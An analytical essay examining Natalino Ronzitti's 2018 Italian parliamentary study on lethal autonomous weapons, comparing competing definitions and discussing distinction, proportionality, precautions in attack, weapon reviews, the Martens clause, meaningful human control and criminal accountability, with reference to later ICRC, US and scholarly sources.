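# Natalino Ronzitti on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law

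## Ronzitti's 2018 study and the dispute over what an autonomous weapon is

Autonomous weapons are, roughly, weapons that find and attack targets on their own once switched on. In *Uso e sviluppo delle armi autonome* ("Use and Development of Autonomous Weapons"), the Italian international lawyer Natalino Ronzitti (2018) examined how international law applies to them and what states could do to control them. The twelve-page study, dated March 2018, belongs to a series that the two houses of the Italian parliament and the foreign ministry run with outside research institutes, in this case the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) in Rome. Ronzitti was therefore writing for legislators and diplomats. Much of the text reports what governments had argued in Geneva, and he tends to give his own judgements in a sentence or two at the end of a paragraph.

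Ronzitti is emeritus professor of international law at LUISS University in Rome and an adviser to IAI. According to his IAI profile, *Natalino Ronzitti*, he has also advised Italy's foreign and defence ministries and served as legal adviser to the Italian mission to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate arms treaties.

Ronzitti wrote little on autonomous weapons. Besides the study, there is his handbook of the law of armed conflict, *Diritto internazionale dei conflitti armati*, which reached its seventh edition in 2021 and, according to IAI's catalogue entry (2021), covers events up to the first months of that year. The contents list from the publisher, Giappichelli, includes sections on means and methods of combat, bans of particular weapons, precautions in attack, and disarmament, but no heading mentions autonomous weapons. His older books,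 listed with the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Mr. Natalino Ronzitti*, deal with air warfare, chemical weapons, terrorism at sea and the rescue of nationals abroad. IAI did publish a four-page commentary on autonomous weapons, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Future of Warfare*, in December 2017, three months before the study, but Adriano Iaria wrote it.

### The law in the background

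International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, whoever started it. Lawyers distinguish it from the rules on when a state may resort to force. Ronzitti places autonomous weapons under IHL's rules on means of combat.

The core of IHL is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, adds to them and codifies most of the rules on attacks in conflicts between states. Its Article 35 limits a party's right to choose its weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules also bind states that have not ratified it, as customary law.

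The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), by contrast, is a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States can add a protocol when a new weapon appears, which made the CCW an obvious place to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2016 its member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject, which first met in November 2017, four months before the study came out. Ronzitti several times places these talks in the Conference on Disarmament, an odd slip for a former adviser to Italy's mission there. Iaria correctly reports that the states party to the CCW created the group. The two bodies have different members and mandates.

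### Three definitions

Ronzitti calls a definition indispensable for regulating autonomous weapons, though he notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. The example weakens his claim less than it might, because nobody seriously disputed in the 1960s which objects were nuclear weapons, whereas governments disagree about whether any autonomous weapons exist.

Ronzitti compares three definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL and monitors compliance with it, had defined an autonomous weapon as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The critical functions are selecting a target (which includes searching for, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it, and the weapon performs both without human intervention.

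In a 2012 directive, the US Department of Defense used the term for weapons that, "once activated", can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by a person. It expressly included weapons that a person supervises and can override.

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that wants a ban, sorted weapons by the human's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to firing. A human-in-the-loop weapon fires only on human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts with no human input or interaction. On Ronzitti's reading, Human Rights Watch counts only out-of-the-loop weapons as autonomous.

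Ronzitti then combines all this into a single definition, weapons able to select and attack targets without human intervention. This wording obscures a disagreement over weapons that operate under human supervision. The US definition includes a gun that picks its own targets while a sailor watches the screen, ready to switch it off, but Human Rights Watch's autonomous category, as Ronzitti reports it, does not.

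### Where the words come apart

Ronzitti is more careful when he analyzes the formula. Drawing on a 2017 article by Merel Ekelhof on why these weapons are so hard to discuss, he finds three elements in the formula, each with two readings.

"Autonomy" can mean that a machine takes a decision independently, or it can refer to the process by which the machine, which Ronzitti also calls a robot, reaches a decision. The first sense suggests a weapon that in some way decides for itself, and it is doubtful that any weapon in service in 2018 did so. The second is much less demanding, since a program that runs from a sensor signal to a shot would meet it.

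Ronzitti expects less trouble over "select and attack", though people disagree about whether the weapon must pick out a single target or work through a list of targets and plan the attacks on them. A missile that homes in on one ship does something rather different from a system that ranks twenty incoming missiles and decides the order of fire. For "attack", he can draw on Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, under which any violent act directed at the enemy counts as an attack, even a purely defensive one.

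Ronzitti considers the meaning of "without human intervention" far from settled. Some take it to mean the absence of "significant" human control, a phrase with difficulties of its own, and others the absence of any human involvement in the weapon's use. Under the second reading, no weapon would qualify as autonomous, because somebody always decides to load and launch it.

The word "lethal" in the diplomatic label "lethal autonomous weapons systems" is also imprecise. Ronzitti notes that some authors reserve it for weapons that armies use against people as well as objects, but a weapon that destroys an aircraft in flight will also kill the crew. He does not rely on the distinction.

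In 2017 several governments tried to get round the problem by proposing working definitions, provisional wordings that would let the talks continue. Belgium's was the strictest. Ronzitti summarises its criteria as total autonomy in deciding on lethal effects, complete independence at every moment in identifying and selecting the target, an unclear division of tasks between operator and machine, no way to control the weapon or switch it off once it is running, and effects that nobody can fully predict. If a weapon must meet all of these criteria, the definition probably covers nothing that an army would buy.

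The Netherlands proposed a definition closer to that of an ordinary weapon. It covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a human has decided to deploy it knowing that no human can stop the attack once it is under way. The human takes part at the start, and "without human intervention" refers to what happens afterwards. Switzerland proposed the broadest definition, covering any weapon system that can do tasks which IHL regulates and so replace a human, partly or wholly, in the use of force.

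The United States opposed all working definitions, arguing that they could not serve as a model for applying humanitarian law. Ronzitti takes a similar view. He accepts working definitions as a convenient way to keep the talks going but thinks they have no place in a legal text. He gives no reason, and the Dutch definition, at least, looks as precise as many treaty definitions.

### What Ronzitti leaves out, and what he lets in

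Ronzitti classifies almost none of the weapons that armed forces already have as autonomous. In general, he holds that a device is not autonomous if it depends on an operator, either during use or at least at the initial stage.

Ronzitti first excludes remotely piloted drones, because a person steers them from a distance. That exclusion holds under nearly any of the definitions above, as long as the pilot also chooses the target. He then excludes landmines and sea mines, because they explode on contact and so cannot select or distinguish a target, and because older treaties already cover them in whole or in part.

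He then follows a study from the US Naval War College in excluding warships' anti-missile defences. These are mostly rapid-fire guns that shoot at a missile in the last seconds before it hits. He names the American Phalanx, the Dutch Goalkeeper, the Russian AK-630 and the Italian Dardo, and reports that 45 countries have such systems. He writes that the same reasoning applies to missile batteries on land, such as the American Patriot and the Russian S-300VM. He cites a paper by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, for the point that a crew can run Patriot manually, semi-automatically or fully automatically. He regards it as automatic and not autonomous in all of these modes.

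The dispute depends largely on the distinction between automation and autonomy. People usually say that an automatic system follows fixed rules, like a thermostat, while an autonomous one has some latitude in how it reaches a goal. Ronzitti offers no test of this kind and concedes that nobody has yet fully worked out the distinction. He describes "highly automated" weapons as having algorithms that let them respond to a threat and act independently once deployed, which, read alone, would seem to describe autonomy.

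Ronzitti widens the category in one respect by including malware that a belligerent could install to identify and strike an enemy system without further direction from an operator. The effects could extend beyond computers, and he mentions a disabled missile defence and the control system of a dam. He adds that the *Tallinn Manual*, the best-known expert restatement of the law on cyber warfare, does not deal with autonomous weapons in cyber operations.

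### Testing the exclusions

The exclusion of ship defences is hard to reconcile with Ronzitti's own description of them, which matches the US definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word. He writes that humans program and operate these systems, but that once activated they select and engage the target with no further intervention from the operator.

Ronzitti's rule about an operator at the initial stage does not solve this problem, because every weapon has somebody who starts it. Both the American wording ("once activated") and the Dutch one presuppose such a person. The rule would also exclude the malware he wants to include, since an operator installs it before it finds targets on its own, just as a sailor switches on a Phalanx before it finds missiles without further help. The guns' purely defensive role does not help either, because defensive violence is also an attack under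 Article 49.

A better defence of the exclusion is that a gun running a fixed program against a narrow class of fast metal objects does not really decide anything. This has some merit, because hitting a missile over open sea is far easier than finding fighters in a town, and far less dangerous to civilians. But these are differences in difficulty and risk of error, and in both cases the machine, not a person, picks the particular object it fires on.

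The table applies each wording to a Phalanx in automatic mode with an operator who can still stop it.

| Wording | Autonomous? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, as Ronzitti quotes it | Yes | The gun selects and attacks without human intervention |
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | Yes | The definition includes weapons under human supervision |
| Human Rights Watch, as Ronzitti reads it | No | The operator is on the loop |
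| Belgium | No | The operator can switch the gun off |
| Netherlands | No | The operator can stop the attack |
| Switzerland | Yes | The gun replaces a human in part of the targeting |

Ronzitti writes that whether autonomous weapons exist obviously depends on the definition, and that on a restrictive one they do not. He lists France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Human Rights Watch among those who held that none existed. He describes the Netherlands and Switzerland as more open, though a few pages later he says the Dutch start from the premise that *fully* autonomous weapons do not exist. A weakness of the study is that he quotes two broad definitions but then, through his exclusions, adopts the restrictive answer without saying so. Iaria, writing earlier for the same institute, had cited the Goalkeeper gun and Israel's Iron Dome as examples of autonomous defence systems.

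The American position looks especially hard to defend. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, keeps the definition almost unchanged. It also requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but exempts some weapons from that review. The exempt weapons include "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. This description closely fits Phalanx, though the directive does not name it, and such defences would not need an exemption if they were not autonomous weapons.

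The same directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons more clearly than anything in Ronzitti's study. A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group means a particular flight of enemy aircraft, for example, rather than a type of aircraft. A gun that fires at whatever matches the profile of an incoming missile therefore counts as autonomous. The distinction still has a weakness, because autonomous weapons are defined by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what their owners intend. A weapon with both modes can therefore change category when its instructions change.

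The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 updated in 2026, settles most of the ambiguities that Ronzitti had found. The ICRC takes "without human intervention" to mean after a human has activated the weapon. From then on, the weapon strikes when sensor readings such as heat, shape or movement match a general "target profile". The technology can be crude and need not involve artificial intelligence. By this definition, the ICRC counts several weapons already in use as autonomous or as having autonomous modes: close-in guns like Phalanx, systems that protect vehicles by intercepting incoming projectiles, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to strike), and mines.

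The disagreement over mines is about what "select" means. Ronzitti pairs it with "distinguish", which excludes mines because they cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. The ICRC considers a mine an unsophisticated autonomous weapon because whoever lays it does not know who will set it off or when. The ICRC has the stronger argument here, since requiring the ability to distinguish would exclude a machine that chose its victims blindly, which is the machine of greatest legal concern. Ronzitti's other reason for leaving mines out, that treaties already deal with them, is sound as a matter of drafting. The Department of Defense also excludes mines from its directive.

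It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, and the ICRC's list of physical sensor readings fits malware poorly, so Ronzitti's extension has found little official support. His underlying idea is that a weapon that selects targets need not be a physical object. *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, takes up a similar idea. It proposes that the definition should cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, including the software that assigns targets to drones. The paper also shows how hard it still is to settle whether autonomous weapons exist. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out the route, the target and the manner of attack for itself, and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest.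 Yet they later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

The ICRC reports that forces typically use weapons covered by the broad definition only against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, mostly where civilians are absent, and that humans supervise almost all of these weapons in real time. It adds that militaries are starting to use them against more kinds of targets and in more settings.

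No definition is generally accepted. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same lack of agreement behind the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. The American text may also change. In June, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

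## Whether autonomous weapons can be used lawfully

Apart from the treaties on mines, no rule of IHL deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so Ronzitti argues from the general rules. He begins with Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which limits the choice of weapons. He then judges whether a weapon is lawful by two principles, distinction and proportionality. Under distinction, a belligerent must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality, as he describes it, limits how much violence the belligerent may use. Ronzitti concludes that autonomous weapons would be lawful only if they conformed to both principles.

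Ronzitti thinks distinction is probably the more critical of the two because the designer must meet two requirements. The weapon must be able to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and it must have a device that breaks off the attack if, while the weapon is in use, a supposed military objective turns out to be civilian. He calls this "highly problematic, if not impossible" without human intervention, but offers no technical evidence. The remark could refer to both requirements, but it comes straight after the second and fits the second better, since some weapons could already recognise military targets in 2018.

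### Stopping an attack

Ronzitti gives no legal source for the stopping device, but Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I provides one. It requires an attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Ronzitti's version is narrower. It covers a target that proves to be civilian, but not a military target that a school bus has just pulled up beside. To meet the full rule, a machine would have to keep watching the surroundings as well as the target.

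In another respect, the legal duty is looser than Ronzitti's device suggests. Customary law requires attackers to do everything *feasible* to cancel or suspend an attack. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and the law does not ban artillery for that reason. But a gunner chooses where the shell will land, and it lands soon afterwards. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike or when. Amoroso (2025), in *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems Under International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of Israel's Harpy NG, a drone that can patrol for several hours in search of radio emissions to attack. A lot can change on the ground in that time, so Ronzitti's argument is strongest for such weapons.

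The other precautions in Article 57 largely close the loophole that the words "becomes apparent" seem to leave. If nobody is watching and the weapon cannot recognise its own mistake, the mistake never becomes apparent, so the weapons least able to detect mistakes would comply most easily. But attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a remotely piloted drone would have let an operator call off the strike, the attacker may have been obliged to use the drone.

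Amoroso, a law professor at Cagliari, comes closest to Ronzitti. He reads the duty of precaution as requiring human oversight in every setting, at least as a fail-safe that can block or interrupt the weapon. But he accepts that examining each shot fired by a missile defence like Iron Dome would endanger the people it protects. The ICRC is a little more permissive. It wants a weapon whose user cannot intervene to have a mechanism that destroys or disables it, with a backup that switches it off once it no longer serves its purpose.

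### Recognising a target

Ronzitti says almost nothing about how well machines can recognise targets, which depends heavily on the target. Amoroso considers the task manageable for objects that emit identifiable signals, such as radars, and for tanks, helicopters and missiles. Machines can also look for the protective signs that IHL already prescribes, like the red cross or the light and radio signals of medical aircraft. According to some reports, the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot, can recognise raised hands as surrender, but it stands in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, where there is little to confuse it. Amoroso thinks machines cannot yet determine whether a school has become an arms depot or whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting.

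The ICRC explains the same gradient in legal terms. An object can be a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. A warship is one by nature and will almost certainly still be one in an hour. A civilian lorry that the army has borrowed to carry troops is one only while it does so. Autonomous weapons are triggered by a general target profile, which works tolerably for the warship but badly for the lorry, because an identical lorry may be carrying refugees.

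People are even harder for an autonomous weapon to classify. A civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who steals them for the enemy loses that protection during the theft, and the two look the same to a sensor. Even governments disagree about the meaning of a white flag, which Canada and the United States take as a wish to negotiate and France and Belgium take as surrender. The ICRC also warns that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which IHL forbids.

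A high recognition score in testing is not enough to show that an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully, because the share of its targets that are civilian also depends on the mix of vehicles where it is used. A hypothetical system classifies 95% of vehicles correctly, military and civilian alike, and attacks every vehicle it classifies as military. On a road with 100 vehicles, 5 of them military, it would attack on average 4.75 military vehicles (95% of 5) and 4.75 civilian ones (5% of 95), so half of its targets would be civilian. If 95 of the 100 vehicles were military, it would attack on average 90.25 military vehicles and 0.25 civilian ones, or one civilian vehicle in every 362 targets.

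The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against enemy vehicles if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. That clearly rules out using the weapon on the first road. It is less clear whether it rules out the second, where an average of 0.25 means roughly one civilian vehicle for every four such operations. The ICRC also writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with the law. Taken literally, that would prohibit almost any weapon that ever misidentifies a target. Elsewhere the ICRC asks only that users predict the effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which is more workable, though it gives no figure.

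IHL contains no permitted error rate, and one would be hard to write. The 95% figure does not show whether the mistakes fall on empty vans or full buses, or whether the attacker could have avoided most of them by having someone check the video feed. It also may not hold against an enemy who disguises vehicles. Soldiers misidentify vehicles too, so a commander choosing between weapons also needs to know how accurately soldiers would identify vehicles on the same road.

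### Proportionality, as the treaty defines it

Ronzitti describes proportionality too loosely. He writes that belligerents must keep their violence commensurate with what they need to destroy the adversary's resistance. This is closer to military necessity, the idea that a belligerent may use only the force it needs to defeat the enemy. The proportionality rule in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 of Additional Protocol I instead prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

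Ronzitti's formula does not mention civilians. A small missile that destroys a tank outside a crowded market could pass his test but fail the treaty's, while a needlessly heavy bombardment of an isolated desert base could fail his test but pass the treaty's. He presumably knew the difference, since his handbook covers military necessity in one section and precautions in attack and proportionality in another. Most likely, he summarized the law badly when condensing it for parliamentary readers.

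The slip also weakens Ronzitti's case, because machines are good at calculations such as how much explosive will destroy a tank. Amoroso divides the treaty test into estimating the civilian harm, valuing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Software already helps with the estimate, and the US military uses it to predict blast radius and damage to nearby buildings. The value of the advantage depends on the stage of the war and on what else the commander is trying to do. Deciding whether the harm is excessive means weighing lives against, say, a bridge. The accepted standard is what a reasonable military commander would decide, which leaves room for different answers. Amoroso notes that even advocates of autonomous weapons leave this judgement to people, usually at the planning stage. Proportionality therefore looks harder for a machine than distinction, while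 Ronzitti ranks them the other way round.

Leaving the judgement to planners is also a problem, because they have to make it before they know what the weapon will hit. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons launched against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. The attacker may count what each strike contributes to the whole attack. If the strikes are unconnected, the attacker must justify each one separately. In a city, the ICRC also expects planners to consider foreseeable knock-on effects, such as the effects of damaging critical infrastructure. Far out at sea, with no civilians nearby, planners have hardly any civilian harm to weigh. This is why the ICRC and Amoroso put so much emphasis on where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates.

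### The American case for autonomous weapons

The United States argued at the Geneva talks that autonomous weapons could, in principle, comply with the law of armed conflict better than other weapons, because they are precise and can self-destruct. Ronzitti reports this argument in one sentence and does not answer it, although it contradicts his own.

Precision is an advantage if it allows a smaller warhead and reduces misses, but a precise weapon can still hit the wrong target, such as a civilian lorry. The ICRC treats the accuracy of the strike and the reliability of target selection as separate matters, and most of the legal problems concern target selection. Self-destruction helps with a different problem, that of weapons that stay dangerous after the fighting has moved on, as mines do. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions gives some support for this approach by exempting certain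 weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they carry fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each can destroy itself electronically. However, a drone set to self-destruct after six hours could still attack a passing family in the second hour.

In *L'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nei conflitti armati contemporanei*, Pertile (2026) discusses Russia's related argument that machines might commit fewer violations than frightened soldiers because they do not panic or take revenge. He is inclined to accept this for clear cases but not for hard ones, such as deciding whether an offer of surrender is genuine. He adds that in war it is extremely difficult to know in advance which kind of case will come up.

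The American argument is comparative, and IHL allows for comparison through the duty to choose the least harmful feasible means. If an autonomous missile would kill fewer civilians than the available alternatives, that duty may favour using it. The same duty can also require an attacker not to use an autonomous weapon when a feasible alternative would do less harm.

This reflects a disagreement about what the law is for. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe two views among states and experts. One is that IHL regulates effects, so armies may combine people and machines however they like as long as the results are lawful. The other is that IHL also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. The ICRC holds the second view and argues that commanders cannot let a machine decide whether an attack is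 lawful. Ronzitti's objection, that stopping an attack without a human is nearly impossible, seems more practical. If so, better technology could overcome it, and AI has improved a great deal since 2018.

### The weapon or its use

IHL distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A rifle is not indiscriminate by nature, even though a soldier can fire one into a crowd. Ronzitti writes that autonomous weapons are lawful only if they conform to distinction and proportionality. This blurs the two categories, because proportionality depends on the particular attack.

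His argument counts against only some uses of autonomous weapons. A weapon without a stopping device is dangerous where a target may turn out to be civilian, but much less so against incoming missiles over open water. Ronzitti seems to accept this when he discusses inequality between the parties. He expects that only a few states will have autonomous weapons, so most conflicts in which they appear will be asymmetric. But he writes that IHL does not require equal armaments, so a state may use such weapons against an enemy that has none, provided it respects humanitarian law. He could not have written that if he thought the weapons unlawful in themselves.

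The legal point is sound, because IHL binds both sides equally but doesn't require them to be equally armed. But Ronzitti's own count makes the prediction doubtful, since 45 countries already had the shipboard guns that the ICRC classes as autonomous weapons.

The ICRC also thinks that lawfulness under existing law depends mainly on how a weapon is used, but it identifies one group as probably unlawful in any setting. These are weapons whose behaviour users cannot understand, predict or explain, especially those that go on learning after activation. It compares using them to "blind firing". The ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. It finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which they would not carry a significant risk of violations, but it does not claim that existing law already prohibits them all.

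The requirement that users be able to explain a weapon's output is questionable. A commander can direct a weapon and limit its effects if its behaviour is reliably predictable, even if nobody can explain why the software classified a particular shape as a tank. Boulanin and colleagues set a slightly different requirement, that users be able to foresee the weapon's effects, keep its operation within the law, and trace the results back to the people involved. Foresight is closer than explanation to what the rule against indiscriminate weapons requires. In practice the two overlap, because it is hard to be confident about a system in new conditions without some idea of how it works.

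Amoroso argues that, with current technology, autonomous weapons can lawfully choose targets that nobody planned in advance only in places like deserts or the open sea, and only if the user can reasonably ensure that civilians are absent or clearly separate from the targets. In towns, he argues, a human commander has to make the critical decisions beforehand. Amoroso states Ronzitti's position better than Ronzitti does, because he keeps Ronzitti's concern about civilians and specifies where it applies.

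### Reviewing a new weapon

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Ronzitti regards autonomous weapons as new weapons and therefore subject to review. The phrase "some or all" suits them because it allows a reviewer to approve a weapon for use at sea but forbid it in cities.

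Reviewers have traditionally checked whether a treaty bans the type of weapon and whether the weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, which Article 35(2) prohibits. Ronzitti notes that the debate had focused particularly on unnecessary suffering, and he insists that the review must cover every relevant rule of IHL. He is right, because the suffering rule concerns what a weapon does to the people it hits, and a bullet from an autonomous gun makes the same wound as any other. A review that stopped there would pass nearly every autonomous weapon. Article 36 is broader than Ronzitti's position, since it refers to any rule of international law that applies to the state, not just IHL.

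According to Amoroso, because an autonomous weapon does the targeting itself, the reviewer has to find out how well, and under what conditions, it can do so within the rules. With an ordinary weapon, the reviewer can leave targeting to the soldier who will fire it.

It is unsettled whether the duty binds states outside the protocol. Ronzitti reports that some consider it customary law, which would bind the United States. He also notes the oddity that the United States, a non-party, reviews its weapons while some parties do not. Amoroso adds Israel to the non-parties that conduct reviews. Boulanin and colleagues report that the United States set up its procedure in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and that in 2021 relatively few states were known to review weapons regularly. This is weak support for a customary rule, which needs widespread practice that states follow because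 they believe the law requires it.

Article 36 does not explain how to conduct a review. Ronzitti mentions a joint Dutch and Swiss working paper with criteria for reviews, but he does not list them, which is an unfortunate omission in a study for legislators. He reports that France and Germany wanted every state to carry out reviews, whether or not it had joined the protocol, and to make them fully transparent. According to Boulanin and colleagues, good practice is to start early, involve several disciplines, rely on empirical evidence and, where possible, test the weapon independently.

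Ronzitti does not consider what happens if the weapon changes after the review. The ICRC holds that any modification affecting how a weapon selects or attacks targets requires a new review, including changes that come from machine learning. A weapon that kept learning in the field could therefore need a new review after every update, which no legal department could manage during a battle. The obvious remedy is to stop the learning before the weapon is deployed and to treat each later version as a new weapon.

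Even a system that has stopped learning is hard to test. Pertile describes how a learning system draws its own criteria from training data, so its users may be unable to check why it classified a target as it did. Amoroso adds that such systems make errors no person would make, and that an enemy can deliberately provoke these errors with manipulations people would not notice. Tests can only show how the weapon performs against the manipulations the testers thought of. Swarms are also hard to test because the group can behave in ways that tests of a single drone would not reveal.

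### The Martens clause

Some participants in the debate have looked beyond these rules to the Martens clause of 1899. It provides that custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect civilians and combatants in cases the treaties do not cover. Opponents of autonomous weapons find the clause attractive because it seems to turn moral revulsion at killing by machine into a legal argument.

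Ronzitti accepts that the clause might become relevant if states fail to agree on specific rules for autonomous weapons, but he doubts that anything so general can substitute for such rules. Boulanin and colleagues report that lawyers disagree about whether the clause is customary law, an independent source of law or only moral guidance. Switzerland has proposed a modest reading, under which the absence of an explicit prohibition does not make a weapon lawful if its use would conflict with the principles in the clause.

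Ronzitti's condition is met because states still have no treaty on autonomous weapons. But the general rules on attacks already apply to these weapons, so the Martens Clause has a smaller role than it might seem. The ICRC deliberately leaves the clause out of its legal analysis and still derives strict limits from distinction, proportionality and precautions. The clause would matter most for an autonomous weapon that complied with all of those rules but still offended public conscience. Ronzitti's doubt seems justified in that case, because governments that disagree about the weapons will also disagree about what public conscience requires.

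## Human control and who answers for an unlawful attack

At its first meeting, in November 2017, the Group of Governmental Experts agreed that states are responsible for the use of any weapon in an armed conflict and must ensure accountability for lethal force. The experts therefore concluded that they had to examine the human element in the use of autonomous weapons. Ronzitti lists this among the meeting's main results. The reasoning is that nobody can put a machine on trial, so a person has to be involved enough in the attack to answer for it.

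The group went further in 2019, declaring that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". But Bo, Bruun and Boulanin observe in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that the group mostly discussed what the law requires of people before an attack, and paid less attention to how anyone would be held accountable afterwards.

### Meaningful human control

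The human element is usually called "meaningful human control". Many states and campaigners want to preserve this degree of human involvement in the use of force, but they disagree on what it is. Eklund's *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Swedish defence research report, collects the elements that the competing definitions share. These include control over the context of use, an understanding of the weapon and its surroundings, predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, and accountability. The 2017 argument is therefore partly circular, because an appeal to control cannot explain how to achieve accountability if control already includes it.

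Ronzitti gives two readings of "without human intervention", no *significant* human control and no human involvement at all, and does not choose between them. The choice affects what an army must do to meet a demand for human control. If any involvement is enough, an officer meets the demand just by launching the weapon, but if the control must be significant, the officer also needs some real influence over what the weapon hits.

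The British position that he cites is open to the same doubt. Under it, humans must always control and supervise British weapons, decide whether to use them and bear responsibility for that use. Yet a weapon may operate autonomously if its operation and development depend on people. That could mean that an operator watches every strike, or only that an officer approved the mission that morning. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy, which Bo (2025) cites in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, leaves room for exceptions by calling teams of humans and machines its "default approach".

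Ronzitti quotes the British position without comment, and merely reports the Dutch opposition to developing weapons that lack meaningful human control and the Franco-German view that a human must take the final decision. He himself says that the ethical side deserves attention, because a machine would be deciding whether a person lives or dies, and that a mistaken attack is nearly impossible to stop without a human. He clearly wants people involved, but he never adopts meaningful human control as a legal standard or says how much control would be enough.

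A human in the process may also contribute little. Bo cites press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets. One source said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a human approved the strikes, but a rule requiring only human approval would have allowed this practice.

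### What Ronzitti answers and what he asks

Ronzitti distinguishes state responsibility from individual guilt. A state that uses an autonomous weapon in breach of the law of armed conflict is responsible under international law and must repair the wrong, including by paying compensation. He cites no rule for this, but Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict liable to pay compensation for violations and responsible for everything its armed forces do.

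Ronzitti raises questions about individual liability but does not answer them. He asks whether the manufacturer can be liable, or whether one should look instead to those who planned the weapon's use, among whom he counts the person who coded the algorithms. He also asks whether the operator who pressed the button is liable, and who answers for a malfunction or a programming error. He notes that experts discussed programmers, manufacturers and subordinates between 2014 and 2016 without finding an adequate answer. He does not examine what a prosecutor would have to prove or develop an account of command responsibility. The answers have to come from the treaties and later scholarship.

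### A bus mistaken for a truck

Suppose an army sends an autonomous drone to destroy military trucks on a road, and the drone hits a civilian bus that its software classed as a truck.

The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Launching an attack knowing that the incidental harm to civilians will be clearly excessive is a separate crime. Article 30 generally requires the accused to have acted with "intent and knowledge". People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

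Awareness that it *might* happen is not enough. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed in the Katanga case that Article 30 excludes recklessness, which means seeing a risk and accepting it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted recklessness as sufficient in the Galić case, about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. The outcome of the bus case could therefore depend on which court tried it.

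The operator who started the drone expected it to hit trucks. Bo discusses an example from the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in which a soldier honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it. That soldier commits no war crime, and the case against the drone operator is even weaker because the operator had no belief about the bus. Lawyers also dispute whether a strike that results from a system failure counts as the user's act. The case is different if the operator recognised the bus on a video feed and let the attack continue, despite the duty to cancel it. Bo expects prosecutions to focus increasingly on such failures to stop an attack. These prosecutions would not be easy at the ICC, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions outside command responsibility.

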